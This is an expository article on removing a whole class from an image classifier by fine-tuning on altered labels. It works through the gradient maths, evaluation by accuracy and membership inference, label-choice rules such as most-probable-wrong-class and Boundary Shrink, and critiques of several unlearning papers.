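# Removing a class from a neural network by fine-tuning on altered labels

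## Class-wise forgetting and the retrained model as its standard

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. In class-wise forgetting, also called class unlearning, the chosen data are all the examples of one category. Afterwards, the model should no longer recognise that category but should do the rest of its work as well as before. One method that takes little computation is relabelling, which attaches wrong labels to the examples of the unwanted category and trains the model a little further on them.

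Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and much of it from one data set, CIFAR-10. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of 6,000 each, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Unlearn*). The classes include airplanes, birds, cats and automobiles. A network trained on all ten might, for example, have to stop recognising automobiles.

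### Why remove a class

Automobiles stand in for classes that someone has reason to protect, and the clearest example is face recognition. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, notes that in some face-recognition systems all the images of one person make up one class. If that person asks for erasure, the classifier should stop working for that class. The board (EDPB, 2026) counts erasure among the data rights that people exercise most often and says it has led to many complaints.

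*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, extends these rights from the training data to the model, unless the model counts as anonymous. It also allows the cost of retraining to be considered when deciding what a company must do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement in January 2021 that required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the photos of people who had left, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

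There are also motives besides privacy for making a model forget. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists removing training data that an attacker has manipulated, that has gone out of date, or that turned out to be wrong. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) adds removing bias and defending against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model.

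### From image to class

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image x into a vector e(x), typically a few hundred numbers or more. The classifier head, the last layer, turns that vector into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the logit for class k is

zₖ = wₖ · e(x) + bₖ

where the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come out of training. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

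pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. An image with a logit of 5 for automobile, 3 for truck and 0 for each of the other eight classes gets a probability of about 0.84 for automobile, 0.11 for truck and 0.006 for each of the others.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class, so only the probability of the labelled class counts. With the label "automobile" the image above has a loss of 0.17. With the label "truck" the same image and the same network give 2.17. Training then changes all the weights w of the network in small steps that lower the loss:

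w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning repeats this step starting from the weights produced by an earlier training run, commonly with a small η and for only a few passes over the data. Relabelling uses the same procedure and changes only the labels y.

### Whole classes and scattered examples

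The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest. In the automobile case, the forget set is the 5,000 automobile training images and the retain set is the other 45,000 images. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Many papers on unlearning study a different task, in which the forget set is a random sample from every class. The two tasks look similar but call for opposite results. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on both. In one, the forget set was 5,000 CIFAR-10 images chosen at random. The original model classified 98.34% of these correctly and the retrained model 81.24%, close to the retrained model's 80.61% on test images. These two figures should be close, because thousands of other automobiles and cats remained in the retain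 set, so the retrained model handles the missing ones like any new photograph. In the other experiment, the data were photographs of ten people's faces, and the forget set was every training image of one person. The original model classified 99.74% of the forget set correctly, and the retrained model classified none of it correctly.

A model retrained without half of a class can still recognize most of the removed images. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed 50% of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained, and the retrained model misclassified only 9.47% of the removed images. One of the unlearning methods they tried misclassified 61.37%. This counted against the method as far too much forgetting, although it would have been too little if the whole class had been removed.

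### Why retraining sets the standard

The retrained model is the usual standard because its training included nothing from the forget set. If the forgotten class is automobiles, for example, the retrained model has never trained on an image of one. Shrishak writes that deleting the model, removing the data and training again is the method that implements erasure effectively, and that it works well for small models. Retraining a large model is very expensive, especially when there are many erasure requests, and the developer must still have the training data.

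Retraining is fairly quick in the experiments themselves. In Li and colleagues' face experiment, it took 397 seconds, against 6 seconds for one relabelling method, and saving six and a half minutes is not enough to justify an unlearning method. The case for unlearning rests on models that take far more computation to train. But a researcher who wants to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one still has to retrain, which partly explains why the test cases stay small.

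A CIFAR-10 model retrained without automobiles must still assign an automobile image to one of the nine kept classes, because its softmax probabilities sum to one over those classes. Zero forget accuracy is therefore the right result when a whole class is removed, but it does not measure where the images go. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) found that the retrained model mostly labels automobiles as trucks. The choice of class can also matter in practice. *NOVO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in vision transformers, raises the concern that consistently classifying a cat as a train might arouse suspicion and reveal which class was removed.

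Shrishak doubts that being indistinguishable from a retrained model is the right goal, because training is partly random. The order and grouping of the examples vary from run to run, so the same data and algorithm can produce different models. The common remedy is to retrain several times and average (Cadet and colleagues used ten starting points), which gives a range to aim at instead of a single model. Shrishak also notes that training sets with no example in common can lead to models with similar weights, so closeness in the weights proves little about deletion. Comparing behaviour avoids this problem, but the result depends on which behaviour one measures. Another objection is that retraining removes examples but not necessarily the concept behind them.

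### Cheaper methods and four accuracies

Relabelling competes with several other ways of approximating the retrained model. Three of them serve as standard comparisons:

- Fine-tuning on retain data only continues ordinary training without the forget set, in the expectation that the network will lose what it no longer practises.
- Gradient ascent takes the training step on the forget set with its sign reversed, so that the loss on those images rises.
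- Adding noise replaces the weights w by w + σn, where n is random and σ sets its strength; refined versions put more noise on the weights that matter most to the forget set.

To judge such methods, researchers measure the share of correct predictions on four groups of images. Forget accuracy is that share on images of the forgotten class, and retained accuracy is the share on images of the kept classes. Each comes in a training version, on images from the original training data, and a test version, on images that no model trained on. Chen and colleagues report all four for CIFAR-10 with one class removed:

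| Model | Retained accuracy, training (%) | Forget accuracy, training (%) | Retained accuracy, test (%) | Forget accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97 | 99.92 | 84.83 | 81.20 |
| Retrained | 100.00 | 0.00 | 85.74 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on retain data | 100.00 | 0.22 | 86.50 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 97.16 | 7.84 | 80.42 | 6.50 |
| Adding noise | 61.62 | 1.80 | 54.20 | 1.60 |

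The test columns matter most to a user because they show how the model handles new images. Forget accuracy alone is not enough to judge a method. The noise method, for example, nearly removes the class but also lowers test accuracy on the retained classes by about thirty points.

Retraining slightly raised test accuracy on the retained classes here, perhaps because the model had one fewer class to confuse them with. But in the face experiment of Li and colleagues, retraining lowered that accuracy from 87.67% to 82.67%, and most of the unlearning methods scored higher than the retrained model. The retrained model's accuracy on the retained classes is therefore not an upper limit, and exceeding it does not by itself mean that a method has failed.

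Fine-tuning on retain data looks almost perfect by these four numbers. Chen and colleagues still reject it, partly because it took much longer than the other quick methods and partly because of evidence that accuracy does not capture. Dehghani and colleagues argue more generally that low forget accuracy does not establish that the class is gone, since a method can change the network's final decisions while leaving the underlying features largely intact.

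### Membership inference

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not how confident it is. Networks usually have a lower loss on their own training images than on new ones, and a membership inference attack uses that difference to guess whether an example was in the training data. Cadet and colleagues describe a simple version that computes the unlearned model's loss on equal numbers of images from the forget set and from data held out of training, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the loss alone. The classifier's accuracy can range from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to nearly 100% if the two groups' losses clearly differ.

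When the forgotten examples are scattered across classes, the natural target is for the attack to do no better than guessing, because the retrained model trained on neither the forgotten examples nor the held-out ones. If the forgotten class is "automobile", however, the retrained model gives that label almost no probability, so every automobile has a high loss, whether or not it was in the original training data. An attack that compares automobiles with held-out images of the kept classes will separate them easily, even though the retrained model never trained on an automobile. The sensible target for class-wise forgetting is therefore the score the retrained model gets under the same attack.

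This makes the lowest score a poor target. Chen and colleagues measure how often their attack succeeds on the forget set. A success rate near 100% means that a method has erased little, and fine-tuning on retain data scored fairly high. But they also treat a rate close to zero as a warning, because it can mean that the model's outputs on the forgotten images are so unusual that the images stand out. They call this the Streisand effect, and they count the noise method, which scored zero, as a severe case.

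Readers of these papers have to check whether a high score means that the attack succeeded or failed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report a score that is high when the attack fails. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the original model scores 0.02 and the retrained model 100. Hsu and colleagues also report how often the attack fails, but when they removed half a class from a small five-class data set, their retrained model scored only 27%. One method in that comparison scored 58.17%. Hsu and colleagues count this as a gap of 31 points from the retrained model, which helped give the method one of the worst averages in the comparison, although as a privacy score it would be twice as good as retraining.

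Shrishak is sceptical of the whole test because a well-developed model will resist membership inference anyway, so a failed attack cannot show that anything was deleted. This objection is strongest when the original model already scores close to the retrained one. When the scores are as far apart as 0.02 and 100, the attack can at least show that something has changed.

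## How training on wrong labels removes a class

To remove automobiles from a CIFAR-10 classifier by relabelling, a developer would:

1. replace the label on each of the 5,000 automobile training images with one of the other nine classes, for example at random
2. usually mix these images with the other 45,000 training images, which keep their true labels
3. train the existing model on this data for a few epochs (an epoch is one pass over the data)
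4. check forget accuracy and retained accuracy, then delete the automobile images.

The developer has to keep the images until the last step. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) see this as a possible legal risk, since the owner of the data has asked for its deletion. They consider the risk manageable because European law allows up to a month for removal and relabelling takes far less time.

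### The objective, with and without retain data

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the objective as a sum of two average losses:

L(w) = (1/|F|) Σ ℓ(x, ỹ) + λ · (1/|R|) Σ ℓ(x, y)

The first sum runs over the forget set F and the second over the retain set R. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, ỹ is the replacement label and y is the true label. The first term trains the network to stop labelling automobile images "automobile". The second continues its training on the other nine classes, and λ sets the weight of this term.

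Each term is an average over its own set, so with λ = 1, a single automobile image counts as much as nine retained images. If the developer pools all 50,000 images and trains on them, every image counts equally, which corresponds to λ = 9.

Setting λ = 0 leaves only the forget data. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) explicitly allows this case. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, run their experiments under this condition because a company may no longer have the rest of its training data, due to storage costs, expiry rules or privacy restrictions. The objective then has no term that protects the kept classes, so the developer can limit the damage only by taking small steps and stopping early.

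*Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh, 2020) describes a partial substitute for retain data. The researchers trained on the forget set alone but added a penalty for changing each weight, scaled by an estimate of how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. On CIFAR-10, with a small ten-layer network, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 60.7% to zero, while test accuracy on the other nine classes fell only from 50.7% to 47.9%. The starting accuracies are low for an image classifier, so the result shows that the method can work but is weaker evidence of how well it would work on a more accurate network.

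### What one wrong label does to the scores

The effect of a wrong label follows from the derivative of the loss. For an image with replacement label r, the cross-entropy loss is −log pᵣ. Writing out the softmax gives

ℓ = −zᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second part with respect to the logit zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pₖ. The first part contributes −1 if k is the labelled class and nothing otherwise. So

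∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

or, in words, the output minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive number lowers that class's logit and a negative number raises it.

Take a network with four classes and an automobile image to which it gives the probabilities 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, 0.01 for cat and 0.02 for ship. The gradient on the four logits depends on the label as follows:

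| Class | Output | True label | Label "cat" | Label "truck" | Label "ship" | Average of the three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.26 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Ship | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.98 | −0.31 |

With the true label, the network has almost nothing left to learn from this image, so its automobile logit rises only slightly. Any wrong label pushes that logit down nine times as hard. This push is 0.90 whether the label is "cat", "truck" or "ship", so at this first step the choice of wrong label affects only which other logit goes up.

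Gradient ascent uses the true-label column with every sign flipped, so at first it lowers the automobile logit at a rate of only 0.10. That rate climbs towards 1 as the automobile probability falls, and gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss it increases has no upper limit. Relabelling starts fast and slows to a natural stop, because its push on the automobile logit equals the remaining automobile probability.

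A network cannot move its logits directly, however. It has to change its weights, which all images share. For the classifier head, the gradient on the weights of class k is

∂ℓ/∂wₖ = (pₖ − yₖ) · e(x)

When an automobile image is labelled "cat", one training step subtracts a multiple of the image's feature vector e(x) from the automobile weights and adds a slightly larger multiple to the cat weights. Automobile images tend to have similar feature vectors, so thousands of them push the automobile weights in roughly the same direction. Automobile images in the test set have similar features too, so their automobile scores also fall and the class disappears there, even though no one relabelled them. Truck images may share features with automobiles, in which case the same step also disturbs their scores.

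The feature extractor changes too. The gradient on e(x) is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ, so replacing the true label with r shifts the gradient by the difference between the automobile weights and the weights of class r. That difference is small if the head uses similar weights for the two classes. This gives some support to the argument in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) that an unrelated label disturbs the update more than a similar one.

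Most of the update goes to the late layers when they are free to change, but forgetting at the output does not depend on them. Habbati and colleagues measured the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forgotten class in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network that many of these papers use. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the gradient's squared size lay in the final layers. But when they froze the last block of layers and the head, so that only earlier layers could change, the network could still stop predicting the class.

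### Random labels and the uniform target

Each number in the last column of the table equals the output minus the average of the three wrong labels. That average is 0 for automobile and 1/3 for each of the other classes. For truck, this gives 0.07 − 1/3 = −0.26.

This holds for any number of classes, because the gradient pₖ − yₖ is linear in the label: averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the labels first. If a developer draws the replacement label uniformly from the K − 1 wrong classes, the expected gradient is

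pₖ − uₖ, with uₖ = 0 for the forgotten class and 1/(K − 1) for every other class

It vanishes only when the output equals u, which for CIFAR-10 assigns zero probability to automobile and 1/9 to each of the other nine classes. Random wrong labels therefore push the network, on average, towards ruling out automobile without favouring any other class.

Some versions draw labels from all K classes, including the true one. Cadet and colleagues do this in Successive Random Labels, as does *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of unlearning methods for correcting mislabelled data. With ten classes, one automobile in ten then keeps its correct label, and the target becomes 1/10 for every class. In the four-class example, the push on the automobile logit drops from 0.90 to 0.65, and training settles with automobile as probable as each of the other classes instead of ruled out.

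This may explain a result in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019). After training on random labels for a whole CIFAR-10 class, the network still classified about 12% of that class's training images correctly. With ten faces as the classes, the figure was about 10%. Both are close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Golatkar and colleagues do not specify whether the random labels could include the true class, but given these figures, they probably could.

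### Drawing the labels once or again and again

The uniform target describes an average over many draws. Whether a network ends up there depends on whether anyone actually draws more than once.

If the developer picks each label once and keeps it, the forget set is a fixed list in which one automobile is labelled "cat", the next "ship", and so on. Yang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSO* that a model with more parameters than it needs to fit its data can bring the training loss to zero. On this list, zero loss means that the model has memorised every wrong label and predicts it with confidence. For an image with the fixed label "cat", the gradient vanishes only when the cat probability is 1, not at 1/3.

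The wrong labels have no pattern except that none of them is "automobile", and a network will probably learn this before it memorises thousands of arbitrary labels. A short run with fixed labels should therefore give much the same result as training on the uniform target, while a long run should end in confident, scattered errors. To memorise the labels, the network has to tell individual automobiles apart, even though the aim is to forget the class.

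Redrawing the wrong labels during training removes the fixed list of labels. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) and Cadet and colleagues describe a version that changes the labels every epoch. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse a two-class model with a fresh label at every step, and show that its expected objective is the same as training on a soft label of 1/2. Individual steps are still noisy. In the four-class example, an image that already has the ideal output still gets a gradient of −2/3 on the wrong class drawn and 1/3 on each of the other two. These gradients cancel only over many draws, so a small learning rate matters more here than in ordinary training.

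A network that settles on uniform outputs will not behave like the retrained model, which classifies most automobiles as trucks. Golatkar and colleagues compared the two by entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability. On the forgotten images, entropies clustered tightly around the value for pure guessing in the network trained on random labels, but not in the retrained model. They warn that this can make the forgotten images easier to pick out than before, which is the Streisand effect again. Hayase and colleagues found a similar mismatch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where random labels did not reproduce the output distribution of a model trained from scratch. Deleting the forgotten class from the output, which changes no weights, came close.

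Training for longer does not make the model match one retrained without the forgotten examples. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in their two-class linear model, training on random labels alone eventually drives the expected logits to zero, even for retained images. If the whole retain set is added, then under their assumptions the model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example. The two can still differ on other inputs, by an amount that depends on how much each input's features overlap with those of the forgotten examples.

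Random labels cannot reproduce the retrained model, but Yang and colleagues prove that better labels can in one simplified case. They study a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained with a squared-error loss until it reaches the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights. In this setting, fine-tuning on the retain set plus suitably labelled forget data produces exactly the retrained model's weights. The labels here are numbers, not class names. For the weights to match, the labels must equal the outputs that the retrained model would give on the forgotten examples, and Yang and colleagues show how to calculate them without retraining. In their test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this labelling reduced the distance between the two models' weights to zero, while other methods increased it.

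The proof does not extend to deep networks, whose features change during training. It does show that random labels are weak because they are the wrong targets. The general approach of fine-tuning on the forget data with new targets is sound, at least in the linear case.

### The argument that wrong labels leave the kept classes unsupervised

Zhou and colleagues offer another account of what is wrong with the targets, and it leads to their own method, DELETE. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output p is from a target t:

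KL(t ‖ p) = Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ / pₖ)

For a one-hot target this is the same as the cross-entropy loss. Call the forgotten class a. Let t̂ and p̂ be the target and the output over the kept classes only, rescaled to sum to one. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

KL(t ‖ p) = KL([tₐ, 1 − tₐ] ‖ [pₐ, 1 − pₐ]) + (1 − tₐ) · KL(t̂ ‖ p̂)

The first part is the forgetting term, which depends only on how much probability goes to the forgotten class. The second is the retention term, which compares the relative probabilities of the kept classes. The retrained model gives the forgotten class almost no probability, so Zhou and colleagues set tₐ = 0. What remains is

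−log(1 − pₐ) + KL(t̂ ‖ p̂)

In the automobile example, the kept classes have a total probability of 0.10, so the forgetting term is −log 0.10 = 2.30 for any wrong label. Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities are 0.70 for truck, 0.10 for cat and 0.20 for ship. The retention term is −log 0.10 = 2.30 for the label "cat" and −log 0.70 = 0.36 for "truck".

A one-hot target sets t̂ₖ = 0 for each class that is neither the forgotten one nor the replacement label, so the entries for these classes drop out of the sum in the retention term. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling leaves the predictions for these classes unsupervised, which disturbs what the network has learnt about the kept classes. To address this, they use the masked target, which keeps the original model's relative probabilities.

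The algebra is right, but "unsupervised" is too strong. An entry can vanish from the loss and still affect training, because softmax ties all the probabilities together: raising cat towards 1 necessarily takes probability from everything else. Splitting the gradient for the label "cat" into the two terms makes this visible:

| Class | Gradient from forgetting term | Gradient from retention term | Sum |
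|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Truck | −0.63 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Cat | −0.09 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Ship | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

On its own, the forgetting term would raise all three kept logits, with truck rising most. The retention term more than cancels that for truck and ship, so both logits fall. Truck's probability still rises at first, because it gains part of the probability that automobile loses. After a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits, automobile drops from 0.90 to 0.77 and truck rises from 0.07 to 0.14. But the loss reaches zero only when cat has all the probability, so the probabilities of truck and ship must end up at zero as well.

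A narrower version of the claim is true. The loss −log pᵣ depends only on the probability of the replacement class, so it does not fix how the remaining probability is divided. If the replacement class is cat, an output of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for ship has the same loss as one with the truck and ship values swapped. But the label strongly pushes the network to rate cat above truck, which is wrong for a picture of an automobile.

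Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this reading better than the one they give. They flattened the masked target by dividing the original logits by a number T before applying the softmax. Every kept class was still supervised with an explicit target value, but retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 95.03% at T = 1 to 76.92% at T = 5 and 18.81% at T = 15, while forget accuracy stayed at zero. Targets seem to protect the kept classes only if their values are in the right proportions.

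These results are puzzling because the target at T = 15 must be close to uniform over the wrong classes, as random wrong labels are on average, yet the random-label baseline in the same paper kept 82.18% retained accuracy on test images. The most likely explanation is the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method they compared, but may not have repeated the search for each value of T. If so, a bad target can do limited harm in a short run at a low learning rate and ruin the network at a higher one.

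They also tested the forgetting term by leaving part of the forgotten class's original probability in the target. With a quarter of it left, the network still recognised 37.30% of the forgotten class's test images, and with half left it recognised 76.80%. Accuracy on the retained classes barely changed. These results support setting tₐ to zero, which relabelling with a wrong class does automatically.

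The dispute matters most when no retain data is available. Both terms of the decomposition concern the network's outputs on automobile images, so they affect its accuracy on trucks and cats only through the shared weights. With retain data, the network also trains directly on labelled images of the kept classes. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, a relabelling method that updates only selected weights had a test accuracy on the retained classes of 70.18% without retain data and 93.91% with it.

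### The early experiments

Graves and colleagues wrote the best-known early description of relabelling. To remove a whole class, they gave every example in it a random wrong label and trained on the modified data set. To remove a few individual examples, they replaced each one with a small number of copies that had random wrong labels. Several copies of one image with different labels come closer to the uniform target than a single copy does.

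The experiments used ResNet-18 on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 600 small colour images each. They compared the method with what the paper calls naive retraining, which continues training on the retain data only rather than starting from scratch.

On CIFAR-100, the network still classified about 40% of the target data correctly after ten epochs of this continued training. With relabelling, accuracy on the target data was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five. Accuracy on the other data stayed high under both methods. On MNIST, accuracy on the target data also fell slowly under continued training and very steeply under relabelling. This fits the gradients, because leaving automobiles out of the data removes the small pull towards "automobile" but adds no push away from it, so the network forgets only as a side effect of its other training.

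Graves and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could still recover the removed class from the model. A model inversion attack starts from an image of faint noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the network more confident that it shows a chosen class. If the attack works, the image ends up looking like a typical member of that class. They attacked MNIST models from which they had tried to remove the digit 3. After ten epochs of continued training without the 3s, the attack still produced somewhat recognisable 3s. With relabelling, it produced almost nothing useful from the first epoch on.

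These images are weak evidence. Graves and colleagues ran the attack several times on each model, picked the images that most resembled the digit, and judged them by eye because they knew of no good measure of how recognisable an image is. The attack also failed for a simple reason: inversion follows the gradient of the class score, and relabelling trains the network to keep that score low. The network could still have features that distinguish a 3 from other digits, and this attack would not find them.

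Their most quoted numbers come from a membership inference test. They trained 16 additional models on CIFAR-100, used the models' outputs to train an attack to recognize training examples, and measured its recall, the share of training examples it identified. In this test, they unlearned a set of individual examples, not a class. Recall was 0.97 before unlearning and fell to zero after one epoch of relabelling. Continued training without the examples brought it to 0.09 after one epoch, 0.06 after two and zero after three.

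Relabelling was only two epochs faster, a much smaller advantage than in the accuracy results. The recall of zero is also hard to interpret, because Graves and colleagues did not report the recall for a model retrained from scratch. They note that neither attack measures how much information a model still holds about the deleted data.

Golatkar and colleagues published the method in November 2019, before Graves and colleagues presented it as new. Their paper includes "Random Labels" as one of four simple baselines. They fine-tuned on the full data set while resampling the labels of the forget set, "so that those samples will get a random gradient". They included it mainly to show its shortcomings, since they wanted to remove information from the weights and doubted that changing the outputs would do so. In December 2020, Hayase and colleagues published a version that uses only the forget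 data, which they called random label distillation. Of these three groups, Graves and colleagues were the first to propose relabelling as a solution in its own right.

### Why "amnesiac" can mean two different methods

The title *Amnesiac Machine Learning* has caused lasting confusion. The paper presents two methods, and it calls relabelling simply "unlearning". "Amnesiac unlearning" is its name for the other one, which uses no wrong labels at all. During the original training, the developer records which examples went into each batch and how much each batch changed the weights. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the unwanted data:

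w′ = w − Σ Δw(b), summed over the batches b that contained forget data

The result is only approximate, because each later update depended on the weights that the earlier ones had produced.

Many later papers apply the name "Amnesiac" to the wrong method. Yang and colleagues describe "the Amnesiac method" of Graves and colleagues as choosing a random label other than the original. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses "Amnesiac" for relabelling each forgotten sample once, and *Forget or Fine-tune?* (August 2026) states that random labelling "follows the Amnesiac paradigm". Papers also credit relabelling to different sources. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* cites Graves and colleagues, while Habbati and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues cite Golatkar and colleagues.

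The mix-up matters because the two methods suit different jobs. Subtracting stored updates requires preparation before training and a lot of storage, and Graves and colleagues recommend it for removing a few examples. It is poorly suited to removing a whole class. If automobiles make up a tenth of the data and training uses randomly mixed batches of 128 images, only about one batch in 700,000 contains no automobile, so the developer would have to undo practically all of the training. Relabelling needs no records and works on any trained classifier, and Graves and colleagues recommend it for larger amounts of data. A reader who finds "Amnesiac" in a table of class-forgetting results should therefore check the method's description. The papers named here that misuse the term use it to mean relabelling with random wrong labels.

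## Choosing the replacement label

A developer can draw wrong labels at random without knowing anything about the images or the network. Other rules use the network's output to choose a label that suits each image. These rules are meant to bring the predictions closer to those of the retrained model and to do less damage to the kept classes. Most rules give a hard label, which is a single class, but some give a soft target, which is a full set of probabilities.

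The automobile image from the four-class example shows how much the rules differ. The original network gives it probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, 0.01 for cat and 0.02 for ship.

| Rule | New target for this image |
|---|---|
| One fixed wrong class | Whatever the developer picked, for example cat |
| Uniform random class | Truck, cat or ship, each with probability 1/3 |
| Most probable wrong class | Truck |
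| Class whose probability is closest to automobile's | Truck |
| Nearest class across the decision boundary | Probably truck, but these four numbers do not settle it |
| Temporary extra class | A fifth class with no images of its own |
| Masked target | 0.70 truck, 0.10 cat, 0.20 ship |
| Equal sharing | 0.37 truck, 0.31 cat, 0.32 ship |

### One class for every image, or a random one

The simplest rule sets ỹ = c for the whole forget set, where c is one kept class that the developer chooses. If c is cat, all 5,000 automobile images get the label cat. The network then has only one new association to learn, but its predictions for the forgotten class concentrate on c.

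*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (Nahass, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this rule as a way to steer forgotten images towards a chosen class. This could be useful in medicine, where some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others.

With a uniform random label, an automobile is as likely to become a cat as a truck.

### The most probable wrong class

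Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2023), in *CovarNav*, take the label from the original network's ranking of the classes:

ỹ = the class k ≠ y with the highest logit zₖ(x; w₀)

Here w₀ is the original weights. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the wrong class with the largest logit is also the most probable wrong class. The rule requires one pass of the forget set through the network, and the label can vary from image to image. For example, it may relabel a boxy automobile as a truck and one photographed at a harbour as a ship.

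Abbasi and colleagues compared this rule with random labels, Boundary Shrink (described below) and gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10 and a set of ten people's faces, the most probable wrong class consistently gave the best results. All four versions also included a step to protect the kept classes. The researchers assumed they had no retain data, so they generated 100 synthetic images per class from the network itself and removed from each update the part that would change the network's response to those images. This protection improved the other three methods too, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the labels rank without it.

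*Similar Labels* is the name of a closely related rule in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*. It chooses the wrong class whose probability is closest to that of the true class:

ỹ = the class k ≠ y with the smallest |pₖ − p_y|

For the example image, the distances are 0.83 for truck, 0.88 for ship and 0.89 for cat, so the label is truck. The two rules agree whenever the network classifies an image correctly, because the true class then has the highest probability and the second highest is the closest to it. They can disagree when the network classifies an image incorrectly. For example, if an automobile image gets probabilities of 0.30 for automobile, 0.50 for truck, 0.15 for ship and 0.05 for cat, truck is the most probable wrong class, but ship's probability is closest to automobile's.

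This difference matters because the method chooses the labels again at the start of each epoch, using the current network. Suppose that after one epoch the network gives the example image probabilities of 0.05 for automobile, 0.80 for truck, 0.11 for ship and 0.04 for cat. Cat's probability is now the closest to automobile's, so the rule changes the label from truck to cat. Once the network has begun to forget, the rule selects a "similar" class that is about as improbable as automobile, whether or not it resembles one. The paper gives much the same mismatch, "car" for a picture of a cat, as its example of a bad random label.

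The paper also justifies the rule theoretically, arguing that the gradient for the similar label points in almost the same direction as the gradient for the true label, with a cosine near 1. That cannot be right, because training on the new label would then strengthen the class it is meant to remove. In the four-class example, the cosine between the two gradients on the logits is −0.96 for truck, −0.63 for ship and −0.57 for cat, so truck, the most similar label, conflicts most with the true one. The gradients on the classifier head have the same cosines, because both are multiples of the same feature vector. Any justification for choosing a similar label must therefore come from the feature extractor, where a similar class may require a smaller change.

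The experiments modestly support the rule. The test removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18 with weights and activations stored in 4 bits. The average gap from the retrained model over four measures was 3.11 points with Similar Labels and 4.10 without them. However, the forget set was scattered across all the classes, and the retrained model still classified 74.76% of it correctly, so the rule may not be the best one for removing a whole class.

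### Boundary Shrink

Chen and colleagues look for the nearest wrong class by changing the image. A decision boundary between two classes is the set of images for which they tie for the highest logit. Boundary Shrink pushes each forget-set image over the boundary of its own class and notes where it lands:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the true label with respect to the pixels of the image. The weights stay fixed.
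2. Keep only the sign of each component, multiply by a step size ε, and add the result to the image: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; w₀)).
3. Run x′ through the original network and read off the predicted class.
4. Attach that class to the unaltered image x as its replacement label, and discard x′.
5. Fine-tune the network on the relabelled forget set.

The second step is the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of fooling an image classifier. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if each change adds only 0.001 to the loss, the total increase is about 3. An attacker has to keep ε small enough that nobody notices the change, but Chen and colleagues don't need to hide it, so they set ε relatively high, which lets them use a single gradient step.

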